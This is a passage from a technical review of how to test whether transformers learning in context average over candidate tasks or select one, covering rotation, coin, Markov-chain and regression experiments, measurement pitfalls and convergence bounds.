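This is because averaging and selection give almost the same output for most of the 15 predictions in a sequence. Averaged over all 15 and over equal numbers of sequences from both tasks, the entropy error of hard selection is about 0.10 bits if it breaks the tie in favour of the arbitrary map, and 0.21 if it favours the rotation. Its posterior error is between 0.04 and 0.07, depending on which predictions are included in the mean. The small network's entropy was also within 0.02 bits of the exact value by the fifth example, so most of its error must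 have come from earlier predictions, where averaging and selection differ. The published averages don't show whether the network selected a task, since an imprecise averaging network could get the same scores.

The entropy error was much lower in the larger networks, at 0.008 bits with 25 million parameters and 0.005 with 152 million. Both errors are at least ten times lower than selection could achieve. But in a longer run with the 25-million-parameter network, the error was 0.167 bits after 200,000 steps and still 0.097 after 436,000. The paper doesn't explain why these errors are so far above the 0.008 reported for the same size.

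A small network can also reach this accuracy. When Dalal and colleagues replaced the integers with arbitrary labels that stayed the same in every sequence, the entropy error was 0.009 bits over three training runs. The integers 0 to 15 are also arbitrary labels to a transformer that learns its own representation of each symbol, so the tenfold improvement probably comes from differences in training. The original error of 0.12 bits may just mean the network hadn't finished learning.

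The larger networks probably have a sharpness near 1, but averaging the entropy error could easily mask a moderate excess. Sharpness is hard to measure with equal priors because a posterior of exactly 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the sharpness. The most ambiguous prediction in the sequence therefore gives no information about it, and nearly all the information comes from the prediction after two examples. A sharpness of 2 would change the odds there from 15 to 1 to 225 to 1 and reduce the entropy from 0.53 to 0.05 bits, but the entropy error averaged over the whole sequence would be only 0.02 bits. A sharpness of 1.2 would give an average error of 0.008 bits, the same as the 25-million-parameter network's.

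Dalal and colleagues also gave the network examples that fit a rotation, followed by one that didn't. That last example reduces the rotation task's posterior to 0. If it comes after three consistent examples, for instance, the exact entropy jumps from 0.06 to 3.58 bits. The network's entropy also rose in a single step. This rules out a network that selects the rotation early and keeps using it, but not hard selection, which picks the most probable task again at every prediction and would switch just as quickly.

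### Maps that undo themselves

The experiment with involutions, which swap the symbols in pairs, is stronger evidence. When the network first gets an earlier output as its query, the posterior probability of the involution task is 0.55 if the two examples so far involve four different symbols. Averaging then gives an output distribution with an entropy of 2.52 bits, while selection puts all the probability on one answer, which gives an entropy of 0.

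If a network selected one task, this one prediction would raise its mean entropy error by at least 0.15 bits. Hard selection therefore can't produce the 2.8-million-parameter network's results. Its mean entropy error was 0.011 bits, and the error in its implicit posterior, measured at queries of this kind, was 0.004. The errors were about the same, at 0.009 bits and 0.003, when Dalal and colleagues relabelled the symbols at random for every sequence.

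The network could still rely partly on position to determine when to check for a swap, because the telling queries always come at the same places in the sequence in both training and testing. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomising the order.

They then replaced the arbitrary maps with maps that move the symbols in cycles of three, so that *a* goes to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* back to *a*. An arbitrary map could be any rotation or involution, but no involution moves symbols in cycles of three. On 12 symbols, the entropy error was 0.077 bits and the posterior error was about 0.001.

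If *a* goes to *b*, then *b* goes back to *a* under an involution but never under a three-cycle, so seeing where *b* goes usually identifies the task. Later predictions of this kind are therefore unambiguous, and a low posterior error on them is weak evidence of averaging. The first such prediction is still ambiguous. After two examples with four different symbols, the involution task has a posterior of 0.53, and selecting it would make the implicit posterior wrong by 0.47. A mean error of 0.001 is too small to include errors of that size.

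The entropy error is harder to interpret. Selection would add about 0.2 bits through the first ambiguous query alone, so an error of 0.077 is also evidence against selection, but by a much smaller margin than in the other involution experiment. Since the implicit posterior is nearly exact, the remaining error must come from how the network spreads probability over the other symbols, or from its predictions for new inputs.

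### When the network can't use the evidence

Some networks in these experiments fit neither account. In the clearest case, Dalal and colleagues randomly relabelled the rotation task's symbols for each sequence and started it with a header giving the symbols' order. A network that read the header could still work out the shift. The 2.8-million-parameter network had an entropy error of 1.28 bits and a posterior error of 0.92.

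Its outputs are close to those of a network that treats every sequence as an arbitrary map. Such a network avoids symbols that have already appeared as outputs and divides its probability evenly among the rest, however strongly the examples point to a rotation. Its expected entropy error is easy to calculate for an equal mixture of the two tasks, and it closely matches most of the reported errors for different numbers of symbols:

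| Number of symbols | Error if every sequence is treated as an arbitrary map | Error reported by Dalal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 32 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.29 | 2.30 |

Further tests support this reading. Removing the header or replacing it with a wrong one made no difference to a 25-million-parameter network. Networks of 25, 152 and 316 million parameters had errors of 1.20, 1.19 and 1.17 bits, so size barely helped. Even the small improvement may have nothing to do with the header. One of the 16 rotations sends every symbol to itself, which a network can detect whatever the labels are. Recognising only that rotation would lower the error to about 1.20 bits.

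The difficulty seems to lie in combining two steps. A network trained only to translate the labels back into integers using the header reached perfect accuracy within 1,500 training steps. Another, trained to apply a shift to a relabelled symbol, got only 18.6% right after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A network with this problem can't produce the rotation task's answer, so it can't average that answer with others or select it, even if it could recognise a rotation.

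Affine maps caused a similar failure without any relabelling. An affine map multiplies the input by one number and adds another, modulo 17. Two examples determine both numbers, and from the third example on, the evidence for an affine map grows as quickly as it does for rotations. But the network's entropy error was 1.11 bits, close to the roughly 1.2 expected if it treated every sequence as an arbitrary map. A network with 25 million parameters did no better over eight training runs. Dalal and colleagues didn't try the longer training or the gradual change of task shares that they had used for rotations, so it isn't clear whether these would help such networks learn affine maps.

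On one-example rotation prompts alone, these outputs would look like hard selection of the arbitrary map, just as a network that hasn't yet learned the sparse task seems to select the dense one. Only unambiguous prompts show whether the network is selecting the arbitrary map or hasn't learned rotations. The network that eventually learned rotations could mislead a tester in the same way early in training, because without the gradual change of shares it treated everything as an arbitrary map for its first 80,000 steps.

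### Coins and hidden encodings

Ambiguity lasts a little longer in Feder and Urbanke's experiment, which uses two equally likely coins whose probabilities of heads are 0.2 and 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the posterior can return to a tie several times before one coin becomes clearly more likely.

Over 256 predictions, selecting the more probable coin would give a loss about 0.34 bits higher than averaging. The transformer's loss exceeded that of the exact average by 0.0017 bits, with a standard error of 0.0013. Even a sharpness of 1.2 would have added about 0.006 bits, so this result is much tighter than the one for rotations. However, each task here contains a single coin, so the experiment doesn't test tasks with many members.

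The coin experiment also shows how much precision the tester gains from the full distribution. The loss difference depends on how each coin landed. Feder and Urbanke also computed the divergence between the two predicted distributions, which doesn't have this source of noise. It adds up to 0.0024 bits over the 256 predictions, with a standard error of 0.00005, about 25 times smaller than the loss difference's standard error.

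Feder and Urbanke's mixture of three families bears more directly on whether a network averages over tasks, but how much selecting one family would raise the loss on those sequences is unknown. Their appendix gives a rough sense of scale. After four symbols, knowing the family would lower a Bayesian predictor's loss on the next prediction by about 0.073 bits. The gaps between the four-layer networks and the exact average are small by comparison, at 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits. Selection would probably raise the loss by an amount of the same order as 0.073 bits, though the increase could be several times smaller, because the most probable family tends to be the one whose prediction is closest to the average. The small gaps therefore favour averaging but don't prove it. Feder and Urbanke also caution that agreement in loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior.

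Another of their experiments shows why testers should report errors by position, since looking only at the end of the sequence can miss most of the error. Each of 16 symbols stood for a hidden pair of values, and the network had to infer from the sequence which of about 259 million possible encodings was in use. Eight-layer networks were 0.022 to 0.025 bits from the exact average after 256 symbols, but within about 0.002 bits after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the gap is larger at 256 symbols because the posterior over encodings is still spread out but not flat, which makes the average hardest to imitate.

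### Improving the rotation test

Feder and Urbanke propose comparing a network's implied family weights with the exact ones on sequences where the evidence is balanced. This would be a good test of selection, but perfectly balanced evidence has the same weakness as the one-example prompts in the rotation experiment, because a tie can't show how sharply the network favours the better-supported task. The evidence should therefore lean moderately towards one task.

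For rotations, the tester can arrange this by training on a different mixture. If only a quarter of the sequences are rotations, the posterior is 0.25 after one example and 0.83 after two. The probability of the implied symbol then separates the possibilities on both predictions:

| Examples with the same shift | Averaging | Sharpness of 2 | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
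| 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The sharpness here applies to the full posterior odds, including the prior. The test needs no unusual prompts, and the exact calculation is as simple as before. The tester should report these two predictions separately, because including the other 13 predictions in each sequence would again dilute the difference.

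## Other strategies and measurement errors that mislead the test

The rotation test depends on reading the network's output probabilities. A tester who records less than that can mistake averaging for selection, or for posterior sampling, where the network picks one task at random according to the posterior. Suppose the tester has 100 prompts, all with a posterior of 0.7 for task A, and each task gives a single answer with certainty. The three strategies then produce:

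| | Averaging | Posterior sampling | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of task A's answer on each prompt | 0.7 | 1 on about 70 prompts, 0 on the rest | 1 |
| Top answers from task A | 100 | about 70 | 100 |
| Sampled answers from task A, one per prompt | about 70 | about 70 | 100 |

Only the model's output probabilities distinguish all three strategies: averaging, selection and posterior sampling. Averaging and selection give the same top answers, and averaging and posterior sampling give the same mix of sampled answers.

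### Top answers and sampled answers

If the tester records only top answers, an averaging network looks like a selecting one, because its top answer also jumps from task B's to task A's as soon as *w* passes 1/2. The best correction is to record the probabilities. If only top answers are available, the tester can look for prompts where averaging would put a compromise answer on top. For example, suppose task A gives the answers X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and task B gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A selecting network's top answer is always X or Y, while an averaging network's is Z whenever *w* is between 0.25 and 0.75.

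Sampled answers can mislead in a similar way if the tester changes the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws an answer. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. When each task gives one answer with certainty, this turns 0.75 into 0.9, so an averaging network appears to have a sharpness of 2. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this error.

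Even at the right temperature, one sampled answer per prompt can't distinguish averaging from posterior sampling, however many prompts the tester uses, because both strategies produce an answer *y* with probability $w\,p_A(y) + (1-w)\,p_B(y)$. Sampling many answers to the same prompt can distinguish them, because an ordinary transformer has no randomness before the sampling step and so gives the same probabilities each time. If it used posterior sampling, some detail of the prompt would have to determine which task it picks, and twenty answers to that prompt would all come from the same task. Under averaging with *w* = 0.7, that would happen less than once in a thousand prompts.

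The tester has to draw those answers independently. If the network answers several queries in turn and each answer stays in the context, an averaging network treats its own first answer as evidence about the task. The probability of its first two answers is then

$$w\,p_A(y_1)\,p_A(y_2\mid y_1) + (1-w)\,p_B(y_1)\,p_B(y_2\mid y_1)$$

A network that drew one task at the start and kept to it would give those answers with the same probability. If each of the two tasks determines its answers with certainty, and their answers differ, the first answer determines the task and every later answer agrees with it, so a consistent run of answers is not evidence of selection.

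### Means over many prompts

Small errors in a selecting network's estimate of the posterior smooth its mean curve, and larger ones can make the curve match the diagonal almost exactly. Suppose the network's estimate of the posterior log odds has a normally distributed error on each prompt, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The network then picks task A about 59%, 74% and 90% of the time on prompts with posteriors of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, and its mean blend coefficient stays within 0.01 of the diagonal at every posterior. An error of 1.7 is large, since it changes the odds by a factor of about 5.5.

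Fitting the sharpness to individual prompts doesn't solve this problem, because a least-squares fit follows the mean and would give a sharpness of about 1 for this network. The scatter around the fitted curve distinguishes this network from an averaging one. At a posterior of 0.75, this network's coefficients are all 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.44, while an averaging network's coefficients differ from 0.75 only by its usual error. The tester should therefore report the scatter along with the sharpness.

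Label sweeps have the same weakness. If ten contexts make the output jump from *b* to *a* at ten different label values, the mean of the ten rescaled curves climbs in steps of 0.1 and looks gradual. The tester should measure the steepness of each sweep before combining them.

### Errors in the reference posterior

A network that averages correctly can appear wrong if the tester miscalculates the posterior. Suppose 75% of the training sequences came from task A, but the tester assumes equal priors. The true odds of task A are then three times the tester's. A network that averages correctly has a blend coefficient of 0.75 where the tester expects 0.5, and 0.5 where the tester expects 0.25. Its curve lies above the diagonal, with a sharpness of 1 and an intercept of log 3. A network that selects jumps at a calculated posterior of 0.25.

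The share of sequences isn't always the right prior, either. If the training code multiplies task A's squared errors by 3, the output with the lowest expected loss is

$$\frac{3wa + (1-w)b}{3w + (1-w)}$$

which is what tripling the prior odds would give. The tester should check the loss weights as well as the sampling code.

A wrong noise level changes the slope. If the tester uses half the true noise variance for two tasks with equal priors, each containing a single function, the calculated log odds are twice as large as they should be. Where the tester calculates a posterior of 0.9, the true odds are 3 to 1, so the network's coefficient is 0.75 and its sharpness seems to be 0.5. Using twice the true variance makes the network appear to commit too strongly. In tasks with many functions, the noise level also affects *a* and *b*, so the curve may bend.

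Checking the calculated posterior against sequences whose task is known catches both mistakes. If the calculation passes this check and the network still outputs 0.75 when the posterior is 0.9, the network does depart from exact averaging.

### Posterior sampling in people

Psychologists have compared averaging, selection and posterior sampling directly. Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, presented 146 people with brief flashes and bursts of noise, each at one of five positions. When a flash and a noise occurred together, participants reported the position of each.

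The sound and the light could have a common cause or separate ones. If the cause is common, the best guess for the sound's position lies close to the light, because people locate lights more precisely than sounds. If the causes are separate, the best guess uses only the sound. Someone who averages would report the average of the two guesses, weighted by the probability of each case. Someone who selects would report the guess for the more probable case. Someone who samples from the posterior, which psychologists call *probability matching*, would choose each guess as often as its case is probable. If they judge separate causes to be 70% likely, they would report the sound-only guess on 70% of such trials and the other guess on 30%.

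In simulations of repeated trials, averaging mostly produced a single cluster of reported positions, shifted towards the light. Selection produced two distinct clusters, and matching produced two that were harder to separate. Wozny and colleagues fitted all three models to each participant's responses. Of the 110 participants for whom one model clearly fitted best, 82 matched probabilities, 18 averaged and 10 selected. With all 146 participants included, 64% matched, 18% averaged and 18% selected.

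That is good evidence against pure averaging in most participants, but noisy selection is harder to rule out. In the matching model, the observer selects using a random threshold between 0 and 1 on each trial, instead of a fixed 1/2. Someone who selects with a fixed threshold but adds enough random error when estimating the posterior would behave almost the same way, like the selecting network with an error of 1.7. Wozny and colleagues also tried a selection model whose threshold could differ between people, and matching still fitted 72% of participants best. However, each person's threshold stayed fixed across trials, so this doesn't test for random error.

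The participants could report any position along a line. But when people report only whether the sound and the light had the same cause, averaging and selection predict the same response, as the models in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* show, while matching predicts a different one. The problem also affects speech, where people hear one syllable or another. According to *A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect*, distinguishing the three strategies would take a much larger set of stimuli than that study used.

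The tester can check a transformer for posterior sampling by shuffling the examples in its context. If the examples are independent given the function, their order doesn't change *w*, *a* or *b*. With *w* = 0.7, the coefficient should stay near 0.7 for every order if the network averages, and at 1 if it selects. A network that samples, using an irrelevant detail such as order to pick the task, would give 1 for about 70% of the orders and 0 for the rest. Noisy selection can look similar when *w* is near 1/2, so the tester should include prompts with *w* near 0.9, where small errors rarely change the choice.

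Training discourages posterior sampling more than selection. Under squared error, sampling adds *w*(1 − *w*)(*a* − *b*)² to the expected loss. At *w* = 0.9 this is 9% of the squared gap between the predictions, compared with 1% for selection. Panwar and colleagues' finding of a close match with the exact average is also evidence against sampling, because a network that samples tasks would miss the average on every ambiguous prompt.

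### Soft weights that aren't the posterior

A network can also blend the tasks using weights it calculates differently. D'Angelo and colleagues give an example for their sequences, which all share the same transition probabilities and in which each symbol depends on the one a fixed lag earlier.

They construct a transformer with three attention layers. For each symbol in the sequence, the first layer finds its probability under every candidate lag and divides by the sum over lags. The second layer collects these normalised probabilities from the whole sequence. The third averages them for each lag, multiplies the averages by a constant β, and passes them through a softmax to get the weights. If $P_k(i)$ is the probability of symbol *i* under lag *k*, and all lags are equally likely beforehand, the two sets of weights are

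$$\text{construction: } \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\,\operatorname*{mean}_i \frac{P_k(i)}{\sum_l P_l(i)}\Big) \qquad\quad \text{posterior: } \propto \exp\!\Big(\sum_i \log P_k(i)\Big)$$

The posterior adds up evidence, while the construction averages it. Suppose there are two lags and every symbol so far has probability 0.6 under lag 1 and 0.2 under lag 2. The exact odds in favour of lag 1 are 3 to 1 after one symbol, 9 to 1 after two and 27 to 1 after three. The construction instead averages the normalised probabilities, which are 0.75 and 0.25 for every symbol, so its odds stay the same as symbols accumulate. With β = 2.2 they would stay at about 3 to 1. With β = 100, the value D'Angelo and colleagues use in their experiments, they exceed 10²¹ to 1 after a single symbol.

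The construction can even favour the wrong lag. Suppose the fourth symbol has probability 0.01 under lag 1 and 0.5 under lag 2. The exact odds for lag 1 fall to 0.54, so lag 2 is more probable. But the normalised probabilities average 0.57 for lag 1 and 0.43 for lag 2, because a single surprising symbol can lower an average by only a limited amount. With β = 100, the construction puts almost all its weight on lag 1, which neither averaging nor hard selection would do.

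This rarely matters on long sequences, because the true lag should end up with the highest average. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the true lag's expected score is at least as high as any other lag's when there are two lags and in some other special cases. They support the general claim with simulations.

They then trained three-layer transformers on sequences of 128 symbols, mostly with an alphabet of five. The networks predicted about as well as the construction and maximum likelihood, which chooses the lag that makes the sequence most probable and is therefore hard selection when the priors are equal. The networks also learned large values of β, so the last layer attended almost entirely to one lag. With only two possible lags, however, their performance on short sequences was closer to that of exact averaging.

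These results are an exception to the experiments in which transformers closely follow the average. But the performance curves are means over many sequences, and much of the evidence for commitment comes from attention patterns inside the network. The networks were also small and used only attention layers. The tester could learn more from the outputs on individual short sequences, especially those where the normalised scores and the posterior favour different lags.

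### Choosing by validation error

The main construction by Bai and colleagues for mixed noise levels splits the context into two parts, runs several algorithms on the first, and measures each algorithm's error on the second, called the validation error. It doesn't calculate a posterior either.

The output is a weighted average of the algorithms whose validation error is within a set tolerance of the lowest. Suppose three ridge regressions have validation errors of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.50. With a tolerance of 0.05, the output can blend the first two but excludes the third. With a tolerance of 0.005, it uses only the first. Exact averaging would give some weight to all three, based on their priors and every example in the context.

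Shuffling the examples would also help to detect this method. Moving an example from one part of the context to the other can change the validation errors, and therefore the output, but not the posterior. The tester could also vary the prior. This shifts the posterior on every prompt, while the validation errors depend only on the context.

Bai and colleagues prove that the construction's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times (log *K* / *N*)^(1/3) for *K* noise levels and *N* examples, provided *N* and the number of inputs are large enough. With two noise levels and 40 examples, the bound is 0.26 times that constant, when the noiseless outputs have variance 1. The bound therefore allows large departures from averaging on short, ambiguous prompts. The proof also shows only that such a transformer exists, and training may produce a different one.

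Their other construction computes simple statistics of the context to identify the task, such as regression or classification, before choosing an algorithm. This is closer to hard selection, but the context rarely leaves doubt about which of those two tasks it contains, so the outputs would be hard to distinguish from those of averaging.

### Prompts outside the training distribution

A network may match the exact average on familiar prompts but not on others. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on noisy linear regression to output both a prediction and its uncertainty. On new sequences from the training distribution, both outputs were close to those of the Bayesian predictor.

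Checking the network's uncertainty is a demanding test when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. A linear function can then fit every example exactly, so the noise can't be estimated from the fitting errors. To give the right uncertainty, the network has to use what it learned about noise levels during training.

When Liu and colleagues changed the distribution of tasks, the networks didn't necessarily continue to behave like the Bayesian predictor. They could still learn from context under moderate changes if their training tasks were diverse enough. A mismatch on unfamiliar prompts, like the in-between outputs in sparse regression, is therefore weak evidence of how the network combines tasks on familiar prompts.

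Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained a transformer on a mixture of linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks. They then tested it on four kinds of function outside that mixture, including cubic ones. On each kind, its error was close to that of the best single-task network. They call this algorithm selection with a preference for low test error.

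Similar errors don't show that the network used only the best task. Suppose one specialist has a mean squared error of 1, another has 4, and their errors are uncorrelated. A blend that gives the first a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1 has an error of 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85, which is lower than either specialist's.

Wang and colleagues explain their result with a theory that describes a weighted average. For a mixture of linear tasks, each task's weight starts at its prior and changes with the evidence. If the tasks have the same input distribution, a task that fits the context better gains weight relative to the others, so exact averaging also favors tasks with low error.

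In their analysis, when the tasks have different input distributions, the example inputs and the query are also evidence about the task, which a tester could easily miss. Suppose each input is a normally distributed number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 in task A and −1 in task B. A query of 1 then multiplies the odds of task A by about 7.4. If the tester calculates the posterior from the example outputs alone, an averaging network will seem to change its blend from query to query for no reason.

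### What a match with averaging leaves open

Liu and colleagues, like Feder and Urbanke, warn that a match with the Bayesian predictor doesn't show that the network performs Bayesian inference. Evidence that it does has to come from inside the network.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied the internal states of small transformers trained on three tasks at a time, such as three biased dice. For each task they computed a *task vector*, the average internal state on long sequences from that task minus the average over all tasks. On shorter sequences, the middle-layer state was close to a weighted average of the three vectors, and the weights tracked the exact posterior. When they replaced these weights with random ones, the outputs moved towards the mixture given by the new weights. For the dice, the KL divergence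 from that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03. This is good evidence that those networks represent something like a posterior and use it.

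## Why long contexts make the two accounts agree

A simple bound explains why most of the informative prompts so far have been short, with one or two examples for rotations and fewer than five for random weight vectors.

Take any number of tasks, with posteriors $w_i$ and component predictions $a_i$, and let task *m* be the most probable. Selection outputs $a_m$. Because the posteriors sum to 1, the difference between the two accounts is

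$$\sum_i w_i a_i - a_m = \sum_{i\neq m} w_i\,(a_i - a_m)$$

The weights on the right add up to $1 - w_m$, and none of the gaps they multiply is larger than the largest one. Therefore

$$|\text{averaging} - \text{selection}| \;\le\; (1-w_m)\,\max_i |a_i - a_m|$$

With two tasks, the two sides of the bound are equal, and the right-hand side is the score used earlier to choose prompts. With more tasks, the bound can be loose because predictions above and below $a_m$ can cancel. For example, if three tasks have posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and predict 0, 5 and −5, the bound is 3, but averaging and selection both give 0.

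For networks that output probabilities, the same argument works with total variation distance in place of the absolute gap. Since that distance never exceeds 1, the two output distributions differ by at most $1 - w_m$. The bound doesn't cover cross-entropy, under which strict selection can still have an infinite expected loss. This hardly matters in practice. After four consistent pairs in the rotation experiment by Dalal and colleagues, the distributions differ by less than 0.0004, and a softmax network that assigned the other symbols a total probability of one in a million would lose only about 0.002 bits.

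The bound has two factors, so the accounts can come to agree in two ways. The posterior can move towards a single task (*posterior concentration*), or the component predictions can converge.

Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, proved that if the true source is on a finite or countably infinite list, the predictions of selection and of averaging both approach those of the true source with probability 1, so the two eventually agree. MDL, or minimum description length, picks the source that gives the shortest code for the source and the data together. This is hard selection when the code lengths match the priors. The result holds even if the examples are not independent and the data never identify the source. Hutter gives the example of a coin with a fixed probability of heads and a rival whose probability approaches the same value, alternating above and below it.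 Selection can switch between the two forever, but their predictions become indistinguishable.

The theorem doesn't bound how long the two accounts take to agree. A related result limits the total squared error of the predicted probabilities over an infinite sequence. For averaging, the limit is the natural logarithm of 1/(prior of the true source). For selection, it is a constant times 1/(prior of the true source), and *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* gives an example that reaches this order of magnitude. With two equally likely tasks, the limits are 0.69 and a multiple of 2. If the 259 million encodings in Feder and Urbanke's experiment are equally likely, the limits are 19 and a multiple of 259 million. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, found that selection's error can be this large even when every source is a coin, though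 mild conditions on the priors prevent it. The two accounts could therefore take much longer to agree with a long list of sources than with a list of two.

### Tasks that contradict each other

When two tasks give different probabilities to the same examples, the log odds in favour of the true task grow in proportion to the number of examples. The average gain per example is the KL divergence between the tasks' distributions for one example. With natural logarithms, this gain is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

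In the mixture that Pathak and colleagues used, each task is one weight vector. If Δ is the difference between two of them and σ the noise, one example adds

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

nats on average. Their vectors have squared length 20, and random vectors in 20 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the squared length of Δ is about 40. With σ = 1, an average example adds 20 nats, which is odds of almost 500 million to one.

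That average is misleading. The evidence depends on the direction of the input. Half of all examples supply less than about 9 nats, and an input nearly perpendicular to Δ supplies almost none. For two equally likely vectors at right angles, the share of contexts that leave the posterior between 0.1 and 0.9 is:

| Examples in the context | Ambiguous contexts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 2% |
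| 4 | 0.5% |

So each example cuts the share of ambiguous contexts by a factor of about four, not hundreds of millions. A tester can estimate this decline for other mixtures of two equally likely vectors from a bound on the average posterior of the less probable task after *n* examples:

$$\text{mean of } \min(w, 1-w) \;\le\; \frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)^{-n/2}$$

Each example divides the bound by 3.3 at σ = 1 but by only 1.18 at σ = 5, where the bound is still 0.09 after ten examples.

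### Nested tasks

Nested tasks behave differently because sparse functions are special cases of dense ones. Suppose the outputs are noisy, the sparse task has *s* free weights in known positions, and the dense task has *d*. If a dense function generated the data, the sparse task fits badly and the log odds against it grow linearly, as before. If a sparse function generated the data, both tasks fit, and the only evidence against the dense task is that it spreads its prior probability over many functions that the data have ruled out.

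After *n* examples, the data determine each of the extra *d* − *s* weights to within roughly 1/√*n*. The share of the dense task's prior that still fits therefore shrinks by a factor of about 1/√*n* for each extra weight. Multiplying these factors and taking the logarithm gives, for large *n*,

$$\log\frac{w_{\text{sparse}}}{w_{\text{dense}}} \;\approx\; \frac{d-s}{2}\log n + \text{constant}$$

If the positions of the nonzero weights are unknown, the constant includes a penalty for having to find them. Two nonzero weights out of 20 can occupy 190 different pairs of positions, so the penalty for the sparse task is log 190, or 5.2 nats.

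As the context grows, the dense predictor's estimates of the extra weights approach zero. The typical gap between the two predictions shrinks like σ√((*d* − *s*)/*n*), so the predictions converge even before the posterior concentrates.

The mixture with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows both effects. Let σ = 1, let the context contain *n* examples with input (0, 1), and let the query be (0, 1) as well. Suppose a sparse function generated the data and the outputs average one standard error above zero, which is a typical amount of bad luck. The sparse prediction is 0, and the rest is:

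| Examples | Posterior of dense task | Dense prediction | Gap between averaging and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

After 100 examples, the dense task still has a posterior probability of 0.14, but the two accounts' predictions differ by only 0.014, and few networks are accurate enough to reveal a difference that small. If the function had been dense with a second weight of 1, the same 100 examples would have favoured the dense task by about 47 nats.

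### Sequences with short and long memories

*In-Context Occam's Razor* derives the same asymmetry for Markov chains, sequences in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding symbols, called the order. With *V* symbols, a chain of order *s* has $V^s$ possible histories, each with *V* − 1 free probabilities. For a long sequence of length *T*,

$$\log p(\text{sequence}\mid s) \;\approx\; \text{fit}_s \;-\; \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T$$

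The first term is the log probability of the sequence under the best-fitting chain of order *s*. The second term penalizes complexity. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54. On data from an order-1 chain, both orders fit about equally well, so the log odds for order 1 grow like 24 log *T*. On data from an order-3 chain, the order-1 chain fits worse by some amount *c* per symbol, so the log odds for order 3 are about *cT* − 24 log *T*.

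These formulas are unreliable at the lengths that matter for a test. At *T* = 300, the length in one of the main experiments, 24 log *T* is 137 nats. But 300 symbols provide an average of only about 11 for each of the 27 histories, and a rough calculation that accounts for this puts the evidence closer to 20 nats. For short sequences, the second formula implies that the data favour the wrong order on average. This is impossible with equal priors, because the average log odds for the true task are a KL divergence, which is never negative.

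A tester doesn't need the approximation. In these experiments every set of next-symbol probabilities was equally likely beforehand, so the marginal likelihood is exactly

$$p(\text{sequence}\mid s)=\prod_h \frac{(V-1)!\,\prod_v n_{hv}!}{(n_h+V-1)!}$$

apart from the first few symbols. Here $n_{hv}$ counts how often symbol *v* follows history *h*, and $n_h$ is the total for that history.

With even 20 nats of evidence, averaging and selection give nearly the same predictions, so the comparison at 300 symbols can't separate them. The paper also varied the context length for a network trained on orders 1 and 3. On order-1 sequences, the network's output stayed close to the order-1 frequencies in the context at every length. Its distance from the order-3 frequencies was large in short contexts and fell steadily as the context grew, as expected when the component predictions converge.

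The paper takes the large distance in short contexts as further evidence that the network prefers the simpler explanation. But the comparison exaggerates that distance because it uses raw order-3 frequencies, while the order-3 component's exact prediction adds one to every count first. In a short context, most three-symbol histories have occurred once or not at all, so the raw frequencies are more extreme than the exact prediction.

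### The usable window

The *usable window* is the range of context lengths at which the predictions of averaging and selection differ by more than the network's approximation error. Outside it, outputs that match one account perfectly also match the other to within that error.

The tester can find the gap between the two accounts before training anything, by sampling several thousand sequences from the mixture and recording the distribution of prompt scores at each length. For planning, the tester can use the published errors of similar networks in place of the network's own.

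For two of the weight vectors above, the mean squared distances given earlier correspond to typical gaps of 0.54 after two examples and 0.26 after three. If the network is typically off by 0.1 and the tester wants the gap to be at least three times that, or 0.3, ordinary prompts can distinguish the two accounts only up to two examples.

Keeping only high-scoring prompts extends the range of context lengths at which the two accounts can be told apart. At four examples, about 500 of 100,000 candidate prompts would still have a posterior between 0.1 and 0.9. At ten examples, only about two in a million would. Training on 32 million sequences, as in the basic experiment by Garg and colleagues, would have included about 70 such ten-example contexts. The network's error on them could be much larger than usual, so the real range may be shorter than these figures suggest. Comparing how networks trained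 with different seeds respond to these rare prompts would help to show whether it is.

### Contexts that stay ambiguous

More examples help identify the task only if they have different probabilities under the candidate tasks. *In-Context Occam's Razor* includes a test of GPT-4 in which every input is a list of five to seven bits. A simple function copies the first bit, while a more complex one takes the majority of three bits. In one set of prompts, both functions give the right label for every example but different labels for the query. Each example has the same probability under both functions, so however long the context is, the odds between the functions stay the same and their answers to the query still differ.

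GPT-4's top answers mostly matched the simple function. Averaging and selection both predict this if the simple function is more probable under GPT-4, so the result suggests which function has the higher probability but doesn't show whether GPT-4 averages over the functions or selects one.

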